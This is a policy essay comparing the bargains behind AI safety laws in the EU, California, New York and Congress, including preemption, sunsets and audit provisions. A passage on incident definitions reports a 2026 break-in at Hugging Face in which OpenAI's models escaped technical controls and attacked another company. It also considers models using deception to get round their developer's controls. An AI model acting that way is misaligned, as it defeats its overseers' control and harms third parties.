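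Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the accord's four requirements specifies when a company should pause.

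Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A company that ignores the accord risks little beyond Trump's displeasure and bad publicity. But the text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. If the six signatories opposed a bill requiring audits, legislators could quote that line to them.

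OpenAI presents its November agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the accord. Zvi thinks that may well be true, but the accord is much weaker than what Altman had promised two weeks before it. A company can use a weak common standard as a respectable reason to abandon its own stronger promise.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his second essay. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build. The channel also depends on each government choosing to report its own incidents, and the other would struggle to discover any it concealed.

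Unless China also commits to slowing down, even a sincere American promise to pause may last only as long as the US lead. The two countries' estimates of that lead will partly determine when the promise ends.

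## What was traded in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

The European Union, California and New York have each enacted a law on frontier models, and their drafts and committee papers show much of what the negotiators traded. Each legislature wanted more than those who could block the bill would accept. A group of national governments had that power in Brussels, and the governor had it in Sacramento and Albany.

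### Brussels

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by use. It set strict rules for software that screens job applicants, for example, but none specifically for the general-purpose model underneath. ChatGPT led lawmakers to reconsider, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model, then the usual name for a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Companies would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, consult independent experts, and register each model in an EU database.

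National governments had to agree as well. In October, Spain, which chaired their side of the talks, suggested reserving the heavier duties for the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for foundation models, and on 10 November Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting in protest. With one more ally, the three could have blocked the whole law.

Their joint paper, circulated later that month, argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. It proposed that model makers follow codes of conduct and publish a fact sheet about each model, with no penalties at first for breaking the code. France had a promising start-up to protect in Mistral, as Germany did in Aleph Alpha, and both companies lobbied against the duties.

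On 8 December the negotiators agreed on two tiers. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, its maker must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless they pose systemic risk.

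Parliament gained binding duties, backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The three governments gained an upper tier that at the time probably contained only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, so Mistral could carry on much as before. The Commission also could not fine model makers until August 2026. President Macron still complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

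The Act kept the codes in a different role. It requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code with about a thousand participants and published it in July 2025, two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began. It lists four risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But it leaves each company to define its own risk levels and its own criteria for which are acceptable.

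A company can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it then has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. France, Germany and Italy therefore lost the argument over whether the duties should be binding, but the companies still define much of what the duties require in practice.

The Commission can also add models below the compute threshold to the upper tier, and a scientific panel can alert it to models it should consider adding. The academics who advised Governor Newsom on frontier models pointed to the Commission's flexibility in a passage quoted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September.

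### Sacramento

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have restrained companies directly. It covered models above 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the bill's scope. If a model caused serious harm or put the public in imminent danger, the developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. For the cheapest model covered, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

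San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. But he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he was open to the state acting without Congress.

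SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, doesn't resolve his first objection. It has the same 10^26 threshold and puts most of its duties only on companies with large revenues, so it would do less than SB 1047 about a dangerous model from a well-funded start-up. Newsom may have changed his mind about scope, but more probably he accepted a narrow law because this one required less of companies.

After the veto, Newsom appointed the academics, whose report came out in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written the vetoed bill, drew on the report for SB 53. The Senate had already passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0.

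In July, Wiener accepted amendments that strengthened the bill, according to the Assembly committee's July analysis. Developers would have to publish their capability thresholds and what they would do when a model crossed one, and report the first crossing to the Attorney General. From 2030, they would also need a yearly outside audit. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, but delayed the audits because critics doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. The committee also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

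To support the audit requirement, the committee wrongly said that the bill New York's legislature had just passed made audits compulsory. It was citing an out-of-date draft, and legislators had deleted the audits before the vote.

The July amendments also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure from Anthropic's own proposal. The committee presented this as a response to the academics' doubts about relying on compute alone. But the same academics had cautioned against tests based on developer size, because small companies can build influential and risky models. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

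SB 53 then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in secret and had 260 other bills to consider. The bill came out weaker on 29 August, and amendments on 5 September weakened it again.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Outside audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
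| Financial test | $100 million training cost | $100 million revenue | $500 million revenue, with lighter duties below it |
| Who may change the definitions | A new state board | The Attorney General | The Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, 30% for a repeat | $10 million | $1 million |

Large developers still have to describe their capability thresholds, but they no longer have to report when a model first crosses one. Assessments of models that a company uses internally go to the state's emergency office as confidential summaries, whereas the July version would have put them online. Contractors lost the bill's whistleblower protection, so an outside tester who finds a problem has less protection than an employee.

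The July version of the bill would also have required companies to report any theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, which is too late to prevent that harm. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that somebody with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

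One of the September changes broadened the law. The July version imposed no duties on developers below the revenue test. As signed, SB 53 imposes on every frontier developer at least the lighter duties that apply to Birch, the invented laboratory with $40 million in revenue. An otherwise similar company with $300 million in revenue would have had the full duties under the July version but has only the lighter ones under the signed law.

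Nobody has publicly explained who asked for each change. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade association. When the paper asked about individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

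In return, Wiener got Newsom's signature on SB 53 and Anthropic's support for it. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also argued that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. The Assembly passed the final text by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8.

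Even after the concessions, the main trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and one other) still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The associations wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before paying a fine, and they complained that the revenue test left out small developers with dangerous models. Wiener could have tested whether they meant that complaint by offering to drop the revenue test and put the full duties on every frontier developer.

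San Francisco Public Press calculates that a $1 million fine for an incident that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 a life. The calculation is a little unfair, because the fine is for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework, and victims could still sue over the deaths. But a fine that size is unlikely to change the behaviour of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

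### Albany

New York's RAISE Act was weakened somewhat before it reached the governor. As Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. It set the maximum fine at 5 percent of a company's total spending on computing power to train its frontier models, or 15 percent for a repeat violation.

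Legislators removed the audits and the employee protections before they passed the bill in June. They also replaced the percentages with fixed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. For a company that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's other main sponsor, says in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) that legislators dropped the employee protections because state labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

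The bill still contained the kind of ban that Newsom had vetoed in California. The version that both houses passed barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would not have had the final say on the risk, because the Attorney General could have asked a court to block the deployment.

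This ban covered using a model as well as releasing it, because the bill's definition of "deploy" included use, except to train, develop or evaluate that model. Building a different model was not an exception, so the ban arguably applied to a company that used a dangerous model to develop its successor. Neither state's final law restricts such use.

The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 12 June, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. By custom, though, New York's legislature doesn't send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, which can be as late as December. Governor Kathy Hochul can then offer to sign it in return for "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature passes as a separate bill the following year. MultiState reports that she has done this with about one bill in seven, and that no legislature has ever failed to pass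 the agreed changes. She can also veto the bill, as she did in 2023 with a ban on non-compete agreements after waiting six months.

Hochul first offered to replace the whole bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused. Her stated objection was that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). After a stalemate, the two sides agreed on California's text with some additions, and she signed the bill on 19 December.

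Legislators dropped the ban on unsafe models. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also omits the clause that let the Attorney General seek a court order. It mentions only fines, with the maximums lowered to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

They also gave up the test based on computing cost. The June bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, while the final law applies its main duties to those with more than $500 million in revenue. City & State points out that the older test would have covered well-funded start-ups and also Chinese companies, which tend to have lower revenues. MultiState thinks both versions cover the most advanced developers, which is true of today's leaders, but Birch would probably have had the full duties under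 the June bill and now has only the lighter ones. The final law also leaves out models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

In return, legislators got a new office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law, paid for by the companies. To operate in New York, large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact. Their safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California's law requires only a description of how they "approach" risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* nevertheless treats the two states' frameworks as identical. If that reading is right, legislators gained little from the change in wording.

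The best-known concession was on incident reports. Companies in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they reasonably believe one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. The sponsors won back this deadline but not the June bill's definition of an incident, which covered the theft or escape of model weights, failures of technical controls, and models acting without a user's request, whenever these showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final text uses California's narrower list.

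The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the list matters. Under the June wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report it, since its models had escaped technical controls and attacked another company. Under the wording that both states ended up with, the break-in would count only if the models had used deception to get round OpenAI's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue either way on deception and risk, and if the company decides that the incident doesn't count, the 72-hour deadline won't lead to a report.

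### The three bargains compared

Some demands in the table are neither settled nor deferred, because negotiators simply deleted them and campaigners are still asking for them.

| Place | Demand | Outcome | Settled or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Parliament: binding duties for all foundation models | Basic duties for all, heavier ones above 10^25 FLOP | Tiers settled; content deferred to the Code of Practice |
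| EU | France, Germany and Italy: codes without penalties at first | A voluntary code within a binding law | Penalties settled; acceptable risk deferred to the companies |
| California | SB 1047's supporters: no release of unreasonably dangerous models | Disclosure of risks instead | Deleted |
| California | Assembly committee: audits from 2030 | None in SB 53 | Deleted |
| California | Wiener: Attorney General may adjust who is covered | Yearly advice to the Legislature | Deferred to the Legislature |
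| New York | Sponsors: no deployment of unreasonably dangerous models | Disclosure of risks instead | Deleted |
| New York | Sponsors: coverage based on computing cost | Coverage based on revenue | Settled for now |
| New York | Sponsors: incident reports within 72 hours | 72 hours, for fewer kinds of incident | Deadline settled; what counts deferred to readings of the text |
| New York | Sponsors: more than a copy of SB 53 | A new office that can make rules | Further reporting duties deferred to the office |

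Duties to provide information survived in all three places, as one would expect from Sunstein's theory of incompletely theorized agreements. The state bills' bans on releasing dangerous models did not survive. The EU kept a duty to reduce systemic risk, which could in principle stop a release, but it let companies propose how much reduction is enough.

### Stepping stone or substitute

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the ceiling that some in industry wanted. Many people who accept a weak law hope that a stronger one will follow. The opposite fear is that a weak law will take the place of a strong one, because politicians can say they have dealt with the problem and opponents can say another law would be duplication.

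New York's deal is evidence for both claims, depending on what it is compared with. The final RAISE Act is mostly stronger than SB 53, with faster reporting, higher fines for repeat violations and a regulator that can make rules, though it has no whistleblower protection. But it is much weaker than the bill New York's legislature had passed six months earlier, partly because SB 53 gave Hochul a finished text to offer instead.

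Choosing between these readings requires knowing what Hochul would have done without SB 53. She might have signed something closer to the June bill, or she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and left New York without a law. Her reported veto threat makes a veto a serious possibility, but a governor who is bargaining has good reason to threaten one whether or not she means it.

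The history of audits supports the stepping-stone claim more clearly. California and New York both dropped audit requirements in 2025. In January 2026 MultiState predicted that safety advocates would try again, and by July Illinois had enacted compulsory audits. These check whether a company is following its own published framework, so they depend on a duty to publish one, of the kind SB 53 introduced. Legislators elsewhere could build on that duty without reopening the argument about it.

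But California hasn't taken the same step. When its legislators returned to auditing in 2026, they made it voluntary. The states that acted later have added more checking, but none has brought back the ban on releasing dangerous models. That ban would have let a state stop a company, and it was the part of SB 1047 and the June RAISE bill that people worried about catastrophe had most reason to want.

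The laws also aren't independent tests of either claim. SB 53 drew on the EU's Act, New York copied SB 53, and California's audit amendment relied partly on a mistake about New York. The technology also changed. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law two months after Anthropic's Mythos had raised fears about hacking, and Illinois might have required audits even if California had never passed anything. Three negotiations and one later law can show that a weak law doesn't always prevent a stronger one elsewhere, but not that it makes one more likely.

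Woodside offers a reason it might. He calls SB 53 "evidence-generating policy", meaning its disclosures will help legislators decide what to regulate next. This hasn't had time to work. California's emergency office must send the Legislature yearly summaries of incidents starting in January 2027, and New York's office must start its own a year later.

The evidence could also mislead legislators. The summaries will be anonymous and combine reports from very few companies (San Francisco Public Press counts five that SB 53 fully covers). They will include only what meets the narrow definition of an incident, so a year with several break-ins like the one at Hugging Face could produce an empty summary. A legislator might reasonably conclude that no further law is needed. A drafter who wants a weak law to lead to a stronger one should therefore fight harder over what companies must report than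 over the size of the fines.

Early evidence gives little support to Anthropic's argument that a law would stop companies from cutting back their safety programmes. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the next month Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, which the law didn't cover. Even if the pledge had been in its California framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

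A weak law can also block stronger ones directly. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models, which rules out a tougher ordinance in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. A federal law could block state laws in the same way.

It also matters who can strengthen each law later. New York's office can consider requiring more reports, including more information after an incident, without another vote in the legislature, while California's Legislature would have to vote on any new duties or definitions. If the Department of Technology recommends stronger definitions in January and legislators adopt them, that will be better evidence for Bores's claim than anything from 2025.

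## Delays, sunsets and limits on state law

Most compromises include clauses that control when the debate can reopen and who may reopen it. A delayed start postpones a duty until a set date, which gives opponents time to weaken it before it takes effect. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A mandatory review requires an official report on how the law is working, though the legislature can ignore it. Preemption determines which legislature may act. A federal ceiling stops states from going further than Congress, while a federal floor sets a minimum that they may exceed.

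With all of these clauses, it matters a great deal what happens if nobody acts, because legislatures leave most subjects alone in most years.

### A delay added after the deal

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 with staggered start dates. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to follow in August 2027. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed the two start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

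The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Basic and systemic-risk duties had applied to their makers since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them still began on 2 August 2026.

Companies that had failed to get the high-risk rules removed in 2023 therefore gained another 16 months for most uses and 12 for products. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. A duty is easy to postpone when it depends on work that others haven't finished, and the audits in the main US bills can't begin until the government licenses auditors. The rules for general-purpose models may have stayed in place partly because companies were already following them, which made them harder to postpone.

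### What a sunset does to the bargain

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that an expiry date mainly moves the effort of lawmaking from the present to the future. Changing a permanent federal law requires a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so 41 senators can normally protect it. A sunset makes a law easier to pass because opponents give up less, but its supporters need all those votes again when it expires, and 41 senators can end it by blocking the renewal.

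Gersen favours temporary laws as the usual response to newly recognised risks, since legislators know little at first and can learn from the early years. Catastrophic risk from AI seems to fit. But the argument holds only if the early years produce evidence and the decision on whether to renew the law doesn't come too late.

"Temporary" can also mislead. If Congress renews a three-year law with probability r each time it expires, the law lasts on average

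3 / (1 − r) years

A law with a three-year sunset would last six years on average if Congress had a 50% chance of renewing it each time, and ten years if the chance were 70%. The federal draft discussed below, which has a three-year sunset, would also extend another temporary law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, from 2025 to 2035.

### From ten years to five to nothing

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate's version also lasted ten years. On 30 June Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's leading Republican critic in the Senate, agreed with Ted Cruz of Texas, a supporter, to cut it to five years. Their deal also exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's rights over the use of their name and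 likeness.

State laws qualified for the exemptions only if they did not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden". Critics feared that this condition would let companies challenge the exempted laws in court. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, written by a supporter of the deal, disagrees. It also argues that the moratorium had never applied to general laws, so the exemptions only made this explicit. On that reading, Blackburn had won a moratorium five years shorter and some clearer wording.

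The deal lasted a day before Blackburn turned against the moratorium and forced a vote. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

Shortening the moratorium on state AI laws from ten years to five was a poor concession to anyone worried about catastrophe. Only people who expected the dangerous period to come between 2030 and 2035 gained much from it. Those who expected it before 2030 would lose about as much under either version, and those who expected it around 2050 had little reason to object to either. The moratorium also offered no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, so its critics were negotiating over how long to go without safety rules at either level.

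### Pressure without a statute

Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a team solely to challenge them in court. States whose AI rules officials considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

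Butler is right that an order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can still make such a law harder to keep or pass. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

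Neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, and other states ignored it. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted a law requiring audits the following July.

### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the federal rules that the moratorium had lacked. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and hire licensed auditors twice a year to judge their safeguards. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the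 federal rules.

In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan says that preemption without a meaningful federal standard would be a moratorium, and that she wouldn't sign one. She calls the sunset a "forcing function" and gives Section 230 as an example of what it should prevent, because Congress has never had to seriously re-evaluate that provision. Section 230, enacted in 1996, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

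The line between development and deployment is less clear than she suggests. The draft protects state laws that govern deployment, but its definition of development includes deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds. A ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, could therefore count as regulating either. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the wording could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office says it would, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and that it would also preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

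The preemption also covers state laws about any AI model, whereas the federal duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. Birch, the invented laboratory with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and $40 million in revenue, would have no federal duties as a frontier developer. It could also lose its lighter duties under California's law, so a company at the frontier might not have to report a serious incident to anyone for three years.

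Few people other than its sponsors and some trade groups welcomed the draft. The House Democrats' commission on AI, whose co-chairs include Ted Lieu, said the draft could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to get state laws struck down in court. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

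### The day after expiry

If the June draft became law on 1 July 2027, its preemption of state law would start that day. The channel for reporting incidents would be due by 28 December 2027, and companies would have until 1 July 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The preemption would lapse on 1 July 2030 unless Congress renewed it, as would the framework and reporting duties, the audits, and the statute establishing CAISI, the federal testing centre that would license the auditors.

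If Congress did nothing, federal law would no longer require large developers to have a safety framework or an audit. The draft's whistleblower protection has no sunset, but it covers people who report violations of federal AI law, and much of that law would have expired.

The draft doesn't specify what happens to the state laws when preemption ends. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a state insolvency law suspended by a federal bankruptcy statute came back into force when Congress repealed the statute, without being reenacted. By the same reasoning, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law would probably apply again on 2 July 2030 if their states hadn't repealed them. Companies might argue that the draft had ended those laws rather than suspended them, because it forbids states to "continue in effect" any such law. A sentence in the bill could settle the question;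 otherwise, a court would have to decide it.

The default would favour companies at first, because the federal audits would have an outsider judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and none of the three state laws requires that. Over the next year or two it might favour safety advocates, because states could again pass stricter laws, and companies that wanted to avoid them would have to return to Congress.

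This example, with invented numbers, shows why it matters that the clauses expire together. Suppose that over three years, compared with leaving frontier AI to the states, preemption makes the companies better off by 30 units and the advocates worse off by 25. The federal audits make the companies worse off by 20 and the advocates better off by 40. Together, they leave the companies better off by 10 and the advocates by 15, so both accept the package. The table shows what each side would get over the following three years if Congress did nothing.

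| What expires | Companies | Advocates | Who wants a new deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption and audits together | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Audits only | +30 | −25 | Advocates |
| Preemption only | −20 | +40 | Companies |
| Nothing | +10 | +15 | Neither |

If the audits alone expired, companies would do best by blocking every renewal. Under the June draft, both sides would lose something at expiry, so both would have a reason to negotiate.

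The start dates are less even-handed, because the companies would get preemption for all three years while the advocates would get audits for about two. If the values build up evenly over the term, the one-year delay in audits raises the companies' gain over the first three years from 10 to about 17 (30 − 20 × 2/3). It cuts the advocates' gain from 15 to about 2 (40 × 2/3 − 25), which leaves them little reason to accept the deal.

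It would also leave Congress with little evidence. Starting in 2028, CAISI would have to report each January on incidents and on gaps in its powers. In this example, the first report would be due four days after the deadline for opening the reporting channel, so only the 2029 and 2030 reports could contain much information before the law expired.

### The FRONTIER Act

A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split the draft into eleven bills. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July 2026.

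The new bill would take less power from the states. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it would stop them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. A ban on releasing dangerous models doesn't clearly fall into any of those areas, so a state might still be able to pass one. Companies would probably argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal power to suspend models.

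The word "new" could cause another lawsuit, because California could argue that SB 53's obligations are older than the federal bill. But the sponsors say in their summary that the clause targets laws like SB 53.

The summary also lists no sunset for either the preemption or the duties. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, has criticised a three-year preemption provision in the FRONTIER Act, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He was probably referring to the June draft, which has such a provision.

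Without a sunset, advocates would keep the audits, but Congress would have no deadline for revisiting the compromise. Because the Commerce Department could never lower the bill's thresholds, dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would stay outside the federal law, and companies would argue that states couldn't impose similar duties on those models either.

Under the US House of Representatives bill, emergency orders suspending a model expire after 45 or 90 days. Each order must list the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary of Commerce has 14 days to answer a company that asks for its removal. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the Secretary does nothing, the order lapses and the company may resume, even if nobody has fixed the problem. This protects companies from an official who forgets about them or bears a grudge, but a lasting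 danger needs a fresh decision every three months.

### Trahan's rewrite

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package that could get a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both houses, and sixteen days after the election Trahan published a new summary. It changed the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the changes also included broader incident reporting, and disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

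Trahan accepted a ceiling when she needed a Republican House and dropped it once she no longer did, which is how Rawls expected a modus vivendi to end. But she still needs Republican votes in the Senate and a president who won't veto the bill. The ceiling was the main thing companies got in exchange for audits in the original deal, and the rewrite doesn't obviously replace it.

| Proposal | How long it would restrict states | What states would lose | Federal safety duties in exchange |
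|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten years | Most AI-specific regulation | None |
| Blackburn-Cruz deal, June 2025 | Five years | The same, with named exemptions | None |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years | Laws on model development | Frameworks, incident reports and audits, also for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No end date in the sponsors' summary | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
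| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | No end date reported | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Wider reporting, and audits of recursive self-improvement |

A floor also requires somebody to decide which law is more protective. This is fairly easy for incident reports. The July bill would require a report within 72 hours of any theft of model weights or loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. New York has the same deadline but a narrower list of incidents. California also has the narrower list and allows 15 days, so the bill would probably override both states' reporting rules.

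Penalties are harder to compare. Illinois can seek up to $3 million per violation, while the federal bill sets a maximum of $1 million for each day a violation continues. The Illinois maximum is therefore higher for a violation that lasts one day but lower for one that lasts a week. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws clause by clause or as a whole. Even a federal floor could displace much of today's state law, though unlike a ceiling, it would let states pass stronger laws later.

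Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of November. Public argument continued in early December, including at a panel on 1 December with Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). If both houses don't pass the FRONTIER Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

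### One national rule, or fifty experiments

Schruers argues that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states, and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may lead some to withdraw from the strictest states. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the association's own assumptions.

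This case is much stronger for AI regulation in general than for frontier safety. Only three states have laws on frontier developers, and they are similar and put their main duties on a few very rich companies. Conflicting rules on age verification, one of Schruers's examples, are a bigger threat to small businesses, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't preempt those rules.

Supporters of a freeze also want time to work out sensible national rules, and R Street Institute expected Congress to use even a five-year freeze to do so. But a freeze removes one of the main ways Congress can learn how to write them. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", whose different approaches give Congress examples to copy. The federal draft borrows heavily from the state laws it would displace.

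Opponents mainly fear that Congress will block the states and then fail to act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia says. A freeze from mid-2027 to mid-2030 would cover most of the range of the AI Futures Project researchers' median forecasts for the Automated Coder. If they are right, the states would be unable to regulate AI development when it mattered most. But the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to reach human level about twenty years after the freeze would end.

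Some of the opponents don't want fifty sets of rules. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, although he plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill in Utah. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. He would then rely on ordinary conflict preemption, under which a federal law overrides a state law if, for example, nobody can obey both. Companies would then face something close to a single standard, set at the level of the strictest state.

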